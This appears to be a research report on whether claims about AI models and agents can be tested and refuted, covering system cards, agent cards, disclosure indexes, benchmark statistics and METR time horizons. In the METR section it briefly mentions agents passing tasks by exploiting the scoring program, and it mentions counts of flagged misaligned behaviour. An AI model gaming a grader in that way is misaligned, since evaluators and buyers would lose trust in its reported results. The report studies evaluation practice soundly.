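A system card covers a released system together with its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, so a card about the model alone would not show customers what they were getting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long. An outsider could test some of the statements in its summary but not others.

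| Statement in the summary | Could an outsider show it to be false? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 is available for general use | Yes, by trying to get access |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are configurations of one model | Probably not without access to Anthropic's systems |
| The model "advances the frontier in coding" | No, because the sentence names no rival, task or measure |
| Safeguards prevent Fable 5.1 from doing "certain tasks" in fields such as biology | Only with a list of the tasks |

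The last statement is a negative claim, which a single success would normally refute. But if a tester got Fable 5.1 to help with a dangerous experiment, Anthropic could reply that this was not one of the "certain tasks". Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish a list of these tasks, since the list could help people misuse the model. It could still give the list to a tester it trusts.

Summaries tend to be vaguer than the chapters behind them. Anthropic originally wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, at "max effort". Two days after publication, it corrected this to "high effort". The original claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, and the change log records the correction. By contrast, the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes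 "gains in various aspects of agentic coding" over the previous version. Improvement in a couple of aspects would make this true, and to refute it a tester would have to examine every aspect of coding that Anthropic might have meant.

A precise number doesn't necessarily make a claim falsifiable. In a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they don't have the tasks. They could run a similar one on their own tasks, but a different result would not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

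System cards can also include warnings against overgeneralizing from a result. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its description of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This useful caution makes the claim more modest, but a tester still can't tell from it which failure, in which setting, would count against what OpenAI still claims.

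### Two kinds of agent card

People use "agent card" for two different documents. One is a disclosure sheet, similar to a model card, for people who have to decide whether to trust an agent. The other is a file that an agent's operator uses to advertise the agent to other software.

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) designed a prototype of the disclosure sheet after interviewing ten AI governance specialists and surveying 370 executives. It would list the agent's owner, inputs and outputs, expected behaviour and level of autonomy, along with the tools and other agents it interacts with. It would also contain "evidence of least privilege", which shows that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. A company could test those limits for itself.

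Elsayed and Jones want software to generate the cards from the agent's actual settings and to update the test results continuously. The idea has merit because settings copied from the running system are more reliable than a marketing department's description, although Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and would benefit. Continuous updating may also remove a claim after it has failed a test, so somebody has to keep the old versions of the card.

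The advertising file is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant to let agents from different companies find out what each other can do and work together without access to each other's internal workings. The operator publishes the card at a standard address on its website in JSON, a text format that programs can read. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include a version, a list of "capabilities" and a list of "skills", and each skill needs an identifier, name, description and tags.

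Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* defines the "capabilities" field of an agent card as the set of protocol features that the agent supports, such as streaming a reply. A program can check such a feature by trying to use it. These features are not capability claims in this report's sense. The operator describes what the agent can do for a customer under "skills", in ordinary prose.

The Agentic AI Foundation gives a sample card with one very simple skill. The table shows it beside an invented entry for the expense agent.

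| Field | Sample skill | Expense skill | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | sample_agent | file_expenses | Whether it is unique on the card |
| Name | Sample Agent | Expense filing | Nothing |
| Description | Say hi. | Files expense reports. | Whether the agent ever does this |
| Tags | sample | finance, travel | Nothing definite |
| Examples | hi | File my Lisbon trip | Whether the agent accepts the request |
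| Input formats | text | text, PDF | Whether the agent accepts them |
| Output formats | text, task status | text, task status | Whether replies arrive in them |

"Say hi." is a fairly good claim, because anyone can recognise a greeting and a working agent should manage one every time. "Files expense reports." has the same form but gives no success rate and doesn't define a correct report. Developer documentation from the software company Storyteq describes the description field as text for "a human or an LLM to read", with tags to help select a skill. If an operator writes "all finance work", their agent may therefore receive more tasks from other agents, and the card may contain nothing that contradicts the description.

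Operators can sign their cards cryptographically, in a format that Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* specifies. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. This makes it harder for the operator to deny later what it advertised, but it is not evidence that the agent can file expenses. The protocol also permits extensions, so an operator could add a success rate and a link to the test behind it.

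### Thirty agents in the AI Agent Index

Outsiders can also fill in a standard form on the developers' behalf. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. All were publicly available and capable of general-purpose tasks. The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects from price and legal ownership to tools and safety tests.

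Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public sources such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts and received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. They did not test any agent's behaviour. "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that something, such as a safety measure, did not exist.

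Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Enterprise agents, which companies configure to automate office work, had the largest share of empty entries in these eight fields (66%), and chat agents had the smallest (44%). The researchers found documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

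Only nine of the 30 developers' entries included results on capability benchmarks. For the other 21 agents, all general-purpose products, the researchers found no published score that a buyer could try to reproduce. A developer may have run excellent tests, but a buyer can't use them to check a claim if they are private.

Even counting the agents with their own system cards proved difficult. Staufer and colleagues list four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study in the same paper, they count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both safety results and benchmark scores. Users of Claude Code can choose other models and change its permissions, so those scores support a claim about the agent only as far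 as the tests used a similar setup.

An index of disclosures can show that a developer has published no evidence for a claim, but not whether the claim is true. An agent with 45 complete entries might fail at most tasks, and one with many gaps might work very well. The entries are falsifiable, since a single public document would refute "None found", and the researchers accept corrections. The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and many of the products have probably changed since.

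Occasionally an entry puts a developer's statement next to outside evidence. The Claude Code entry includes Anthropic's statement that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. It also cites site operators' accounts of very heavy crawling, and of some crawlers that appeared to ignore the owner's wishes until new rules took effect. The operators could dispute Anthropic's statement because it was specific and they could observe the visits themselves, whereas few buyers are as well placed to check a claim like "finance work".

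### How much remains blank

Other researchers have found similar gaps in how test results are reported. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They scored each benchmark's documentation against 28 fields, including its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, the equivalent of three complete fields.

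That figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues gathered the information largely with software and had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, many fields may have been left blank even though a paper contains the answer. A reader who has only the published score would still have to find that paper.

More troublingly, the researchers found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from only the developer or only outsiders. Of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, 94 showed a difference above the researchers' 5% threshold. These differences don't prove that anyone was wrong, because the organisations may have used different settings, and 96.5% of the results were reported without at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

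Published research on agents has a somewhat different weakness. In *AGENT-O*, Li and Tao (2026) assessed 279 papers on AI agents for healthcare. They scored each paper out of 100, with up to 25 points for describing the agent's architecture, 25 for its evaluation, 20 for the origin of its data and code, 20 for governance and safety, and 10 for benchmark procedures. Partial reporting earned half the points. The median score was 67.5, which is what a paper would earn if it described its evaluation and benchmark procedures fully and everything else partially.

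Reporting on architecture was incomplete in 84.6% of the papers to which it applied, compared with 25.8% for evaluation. So readers can usually find out how researchers tested an agent, but often not exactly what they tested. "Incomplete" includes partial descriptions, and only 32 papers omitted the architecture altogether. A language model, GPT-5.1, assigned the labels, and Li and Tao did not have several human reviewers check them, so the percentages are best read as estimates.

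### Description without commitment

A developer may fill in every field of a card honestly and still commit to very little. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) criticises model cards and system cards as "largely descriptive" because they cover how developers trained and tested a system but not how it must behave in use.

The smile detector's card lists finding smiling photographs automatically as an intended use and gives error rates for photographs of celebrities. If somebody repeats the test on the same version and gets very different rates, the card contains a mistake. But if somebody tries the program on holiday photographs and it makes three times as many errors, the card is still correct, because it records the results of one test and gives no error rate for the intended use. None of the nine sections calls for the developer to state what result would show that the program is unfit for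 that use.

The stated limits are often no firmer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest wording such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which a program can check. But in their own card for the toxicity classifier, they recommend it for "a wide range of use cases". They also let developers define intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, so "general office work" would be an acceptable entry for an agent.

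The cards could include a compulsory field for the result that would refute the claim, but stricter forms have drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues observe that earlier forms and checklists duplicated work and that few evaluators adopted them. They therefore built their cards from existing records, accept incomplete cards, and chose not to set a pass mark. Developers may also disclose less if they expect a card to be used against them. A modest card with real test results may be more useful to a buyer than a strict template that nobody fills in.

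Some of the newer formats make it harder to claim more than a result shows. Reuel and colleagues trace every score from a family of benchmarks down to a single measure. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement about accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis, so readers can see how small a part of mathematics the number covers. Li and Tao's format, which is for systems, separates the role a model plays in an agent, the published version of the model, and the particular deployment that produced a result, so that a developer can't transfer a score from one version to another without disclosing it. Neither format includes a threshold for success, and Li and Tao state that theirs does not assess an agent's quality.

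Policy Cards come closer to a commitment. Mavračić designed them as machine-readable rules for a particular deployment, which software can enforce while the agent runs. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to refer it to a person. In a banking example, the agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the recipient is not new and a few other conditions hold. If the recipient is new and the amount is £1,000 or more, the agent must refer the decision to a person. It must refuse any payment if the customer has not passed the identity check.

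The bank's card also has numerical targets and conditions for automatic failure. At most 1% of payment attempts in a 30-day window may break the rules, and a single transfer without an identity check triggers an immediate review. The developer has therefore stated in advance which observations would show that the agent is failing to meet the card's requirements. The card can also include start and end dates for its validity, which would stop a company from relying on an old card indefinitely.

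Explicit rules also let a reader find mistakes without running the agent. For example, none of the three rules that Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of £500 to a new recipient. The rule that allows payments excludes new recipients, the referral rule applies to them only from £1,000, and the refusal rule doesn't apply. The full card may contain another rule that covers this payment, but a reader would probably miss such a gap if the card only described "appropriate caution with new recipients".

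But an agent can stay within the limits set by a Policy Card without being any good at its job. An agent that declined every payment would have a violation rate of zero under the printed rules. A capability claim concerns what the agent achieves, and a developer could make one in the card's section for targets. For example, the developer could state that the expense agent will file at least 90% of eligible reports correctly in each 30-day window, and that any access to a salary file is an automatic failure. The validation software could confirm that the target was in the proper format, but the developer would still have to define the eligible reports and the test of success.

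## The case for benchmark results

The designer of a benchmark settles both points in advance by fixing a list of tasks and a rule for scoring them. A list also avoids the main difficulty with operating conditions, which is that nobody can say exactly which requests a phrase like "routine office requests" covers. Anyone can check whether a task is on a list of 200.

Claims about benchmark results can be shown to be false. If a developer reports that its agent completed 78% of the tasks on a public benchmark, an outsider with access to the agent and the tasks may repeat the test and get 60%. Nobody could test the claim that an agent "advances the frontier in coding" in this way. Two developers can also run their agents on the same tasks and compare the results without first agreeing on what coding ability is. And if somebody else built the benchmark, the developer can't leave out the tasks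 its agent does badly on, although it can still choose which benchmarks to report.

### From task to grade

METR, a research non-profit, runs one of the best-known agent benchmarks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person between a second and about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions (such as "train this classifier"), a place to submit the solution, and a program that marks the solution as a success or a failure (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

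According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first connect the model to a harness and try it on a small development set of tasks. They use this set to choose the harness that suits the model and to fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then do six independent runs of each task in a separate, larger test set. In each run, the agent works through the task in many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens, and the scoring program grades the result.

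The batch of about 1,000 runs takes a day in theory, but it actually takes at least a week or two because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair. Testers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the grade. So even an automatic score depends on human decisions about harnesses, broken tasks and cheating, and anyone repeating the test needs to know what those decisions were.

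METR publishes its data on individual runs, so outsiders can check its calculations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs for the 228 tasks. Repeating the runs is harder, because only 34 of the tasks are public. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, but outsiders then have to trust METR about most of the test. Models can also become unavailable, and people can go on quoting their scores for years after anyone could check them. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because the public could no longer use some of them.

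### One score, two kinds of accuracy

A score of 78% literally means that a scoring program marked 78% of a particular set of runs as successes. A lower score next month wouldn't make this false, because it describes only those past runs. A buyer wants to know how often the agent would succeed if it attempted the same tasks again, or other tasks like them.

These are different quantities, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, give them separate names. They wrote the report, numbered AI 800-3, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential items similar to them. Suppose the benchmark has *n* items, and the agent succeeds on item *i* with probability pᵢ. Then:

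benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

generalized accuracy = E(p)

E(p) is the average of p over the whole population of items that the benchmark represents. If an evaluator runs every item equally often, the share of successful runs is an estimate of both quantities, but its uncertainty is different for each. With *k* runs per item, the standard formulas for the variance of the estimate are:

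for benchmark accuracy: W / (n × k)

for generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × k)

W is the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) and measures how much results vary between runs of the same item. B measures how much p varies between items. More runs shrink the W term, so an evaluator who does enough runs can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly. But B / n shrinks only with more items, because it reflects uncertainty about how the agent would do on untested items.

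Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 expense reports, and the expense agent attempts each one ten times. It gets 80 right every time, 10 right in half the runs, and 10 wrong every time, for a score of 85%. If the observed rates are close to the true probabilities, W is 0.025 and B is 0.1025. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

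| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | These 100 | All reports of the same kind |
| Estimate | 85% | 85% |
| Standard error | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 84% to 86% | 79% to 91% |
| Claim of at least 90% | Refuted | Not refuted |

The same 1,000 runs refute the claim that the agent files at least 90% of the tested reports correctly, but not the broader claim that it does so for reports like them. Running each report 1,000 times would leave the interval for the broader claim at 79% to 91%. With 400 reports and the same pattern of results, that interval would narrow to between 82% and 88%, which would refute the broader claim too.

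An evaluator could easily get both intervals wrong by treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent tests. The resulting interval, 83% to 87%, would be too wide for a claim about these reports and too narrow for a claim about reports in general. The mistake matters in real data, such as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's runs had been independent in this way, all of a model's runs at a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so a repeated run often adds little information.

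The wider interval also assumes that the items are a random sample of the population, which is true of few benchmarks. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January post that it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. It also acknowledges that the distribution behind its suite is not well defined. The population is then something like "tasks that METR might have written", and a company can't assume that its own work resembles those tasks.

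### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They wanted to see whether a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields use routinely, would measure accuracy more precisely than simple averages. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

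log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the difficulties together from all the answers.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows that the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, simple averages had the widest intervals and mixed models the narrowest. The extra precision depends on more assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, but evaluators can check some of them against the data. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully write "our model beats theirs on GPQA-Diamond" without good evidence for "our model is better at science questions".

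The method also shows differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, they tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the logic questions, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. A user could learn to avoid the table questions that a model gets wrong, but would find it harder to predict its mistakes in logic.

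### Claims in human time

A buyer can't tell from a score of 85% how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with more familiar units, the 50% time horizon. An agent's horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

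To find the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It has no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks, and relies on an expert's figure for those. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, found by setting the probability to 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when β is 1 but about 71 minutes when β is 0.6. At the lower β, a "12-hour agent" might fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

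The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Anyone who needs a firm claim about 80% reliability would do better to count successes on tasks of the relevant length.

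An agent that succeeds "half the time" could do so on each task or only on average across tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take experts 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in difficulty. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally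 difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A tester can still refute a claim about a time horizon. Suppose a developer claims that its agent has a 50% horizon of at least five hours on software tasks like METR's. A tester could collect 40 new tasks that take experts about five hours and run the agent once on each. If the claim is true, and success on one task doesn't affect the others, the chance of 14 or fewer successes is at most about 4%. The developer and tester could agree beforehand that such a result refutes the claim.

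They would also have to agree on the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a "five-hour task" with only one timed attempt could easily be a two-hour or a twelve-hour task. Unless the claim specifies who times the tasks and how, a developer whose agent fails can say that the tasks were too long. Claims about the long-term trend are less sensitive to such errors. Doubling every seven months produces an elevenfold increase in two years, which would still be visible despite an error of a factor of two.

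A suite can also become too easy to test a claim. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite of 228 tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In November, METR released an update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

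These figures don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. The method also can't yet support claims of near-perfect reliability, which a company would want before letting an agent make payments. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

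### Official guidance on reporting scores

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. NIST appears not to have published a final version, and an international guide from July still cites the draft.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. Evaluators should document what ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, qualify their claims, and not generalise a result beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

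As quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A reader could recalculate both intervals in the expense example from item-level results, but not from the 85% alone. NIST also warns that the statistics may leave out other sources of variation, such as prompt format.

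The Princeton researchers recommend qualifying claims further by stating whether the agent is meant to assist a person or work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an unsupervised agent. They would also stop developers from presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability.

The July guide is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Singapore. Singapore's AI safety institute hosts the guide on its website. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an announcement by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guide as the network's first such guidance.

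The network wants evaluators to define the ability precisely before the test and to acknowledge what the test leaves out. They should record the model version, the company serving it, the exact test code version, the prompts and the scoring settings. If they run an item several times, they should state how they combine the results. The glossary also lists preregistration as best practice, including the approval of draft reports of the results before testers set up the model.

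The network recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on different items from those they use for the final score, so that they don't tailor the setup to the test. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the score as a starting point. On a small benchmark, this makes the result much less precise. If the expense benchmark kept only 25 of its 100 reports for the final score, the interval for reports in general would widen from 79–91% to about 72–98%. The network accepts that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big share for tuning.

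The guide does not cover evaluations of agents, although the network thinks the guide's practices apply to many of them. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

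## The case for fitting the evidence to the claim

A developer whose agent scores 85% on a benchmark still has to decide what to claim based on that score. The developer could cite it to support either "it files most reports like these" or "it understands company finance", but the second claim needs far more evidence. Some researchers therefore want developers to write the claim first and then work out what evidence it needs.

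### An olympiad score and two claims

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, base their framework on psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing. They start with the claim's object, meaning what the claim is about, which can be a criterion or a construct. A *criterion* is something a tester can measure directly, such as the share of questions in a linear algebra textbook that a system answers correctly. A *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, is abstract, and a tester can measure only signs of it.

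The developer then compares the object with what somebody measured. If the two differ, the developer has to show either that the measurement predicts the object directly or that both depend on an intermediate ability. The claim needs more evidence as the difference grows.

Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One developer claims that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. Another claims that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues find the first claim reasonable because they think olympiad problems often involve advanced techniques, including linear algebra. The second claim goes much further beyond the evidence, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and an olympiad score provides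 little evidence of these.

Their case for the narrow claim is weaker than it looks, because olympiad problems come mostly from school algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and contestants can solve them without having studied linear algebra. But anyone who doubts that claim can give the system a few hundred textbook questions and count the correct answers. No single test could settle the broad claim, because people would first have to agree on what expert reasoning includes. The olympiad score alone doesn't support the broad claim, though other evidence may well do so.

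### Five kinds of validity

In testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, so a test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Salaudeen and colleagues focus on five kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What the developer has to show | Possible evidence for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant cases | The test reports include every type of expense in the claim |
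| Criterion | The score predicts or agrees with an accepted standard | Agents with higher scores make fewer errors that auditors later find |
| Construct | The score reflects the intended ability and nothing else | Scores follow other tests of financial judgement, and not tests of reading blurred print |
| External | The result holds in other settings | Success rates are similar at companies that took no part in the test |
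| Consequential | Relying on the result has acceptable effects | Companies that trusted the score did not make more wrong payments |

A developer always has to establish content and external validity. These are the main concerns when the developer has directly measured what it makes a claim about. Criterion validity matters most when the developer has measured one thing and makes a claim about another, for instance when it tests an agent on written questions about invoices and then claims the agent can file reports.

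Construct validity is the hardest to establish, and it has three parts. The test must reflect the internal structure of the ability (*structural* validity), agree with other tests of the same ability (*convergent* validity) and differ from tests of unrelated abilities (*discriminant* validity). All three depend on what psychologists call a nomological network, a map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation has no explicit map of this kind. A developer who claims that its agent has "financial judgement" therefore can't yet complete the argument that its tests support the claim, however many tests it runs.

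They apply the scheme to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Experts wrote the questions, so a high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind, although some topics may be missing. The score is weaker evidence for a claim about science questions in general, because GPQA's designers did not check whether scores predict results in real graduate exams. It is weaker still for a claim about reasoning, since a model might score well through knowledge or memory. Developers make the claim about reasoning anyway. Anthropic, for example, has presented GPQA results as a sign of "graduate-level reasoning".

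Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by four of the same researchers, reduces the method to three questions: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? According to the brief, accurate arithmetic may support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly the claim that it is intelligent.

A claim can match its evidence and still be impossible to refute. "Model A can be used as a calculator" gives no error rate and no range of numbers, so its developer could excuse any wrong sum. Salaudeen and colleagues give a pattern for claims about criteria that is closer to falsifiable, such as "a higher GPQA accuracy predicts a higher PhD qualifying exam accuracy". Someone could check this by giving both tests to a dozen models, and might find no relation. But this claim is about models in general, so a buyer would still not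 know how often a particular product succeeds.

### Assumptions as spans of a bridge

The measurement theorist Michael Kane holds that validating a test score means making an argument from the score to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this account to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw. The researcher first defines the inference and then lists the assumptions that would make it follow from the scores. The next step is to look for evidence for and against each assumption, and the last is to narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

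As in Duhem's problem, a false conclusion drawn from correct scores means that some assumption was false, and a list written in advance identifies the assumptions to check. But the conclusion can still be true when an assumption is false. The scores no longer support the conclusion in that case, so a buyer should treat the claim as unsupported rather than refuted.

Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span can bring down the whole crossing. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions for each step:

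- *Generalization* goes from the test items to others from the same source. The test data must be independent of the model, a random sample, and large enough.
- *Extrapolation* goes to other benchmarks. Performance must hold up on related problems and data, and the score must be informative about other ways of scoring.
- *Conceptualization* goes to the task in general. The benchmark must capture the essentials of the task, its data must represent the full range, and its scoring rule must reflect success.

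Abstract claims are fragile because they need more of these conditions to hold. If each condition independently had a 95% chance of holding, the three conditions for generalization would all hold 86% of the time, but all eight would hold only 66% of the time. A claim about a hidden ability also needs a theory of that ability and test items that represent what the theory predicts. The calculation is a simplification, because conditions can hold partially and weaker ones are sometimes enough.

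ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs label photographs, shows how the last step works. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When another team collected new photographs by the same method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring rule also allowed five guesses per photograph, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as fully correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere. An agent's developer may likewise have good evidence that a new version is better than the last one, but poor evidence that it is 96% accurate.

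Claims that something is impossible need extra assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of more than 4,200 American families to predict how 15-year-olds were doing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting material hardship was 0.23. This result would show that nobody can predict such outcomes only if the models were varied enough, the data plentiful enough and no important facts missing. Later interviews with 40 of the families revealed facts missing from the data, such as one child's support from people outside her immediate family. In another study, predictions of the hourly wages of people in their forties scored 0.53 on the same scale. A developer that claims its agent "cannot" do something needs similar assumptions about how thoroughly the testers tried.

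Kane also separates believing a score from acting on it. Even if an expense agent does file 95% of reports correctly, letting it pay them unsupervised could be a mistake when the other 5% include the largest sums.

### Predicting individual results

The strictest way to fit evidence to a claim is to predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method for this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). It rates tasks and models on the same scales.

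They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve a task at level 3, and one in 1,000 a task at level 4. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

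GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, and agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The team then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

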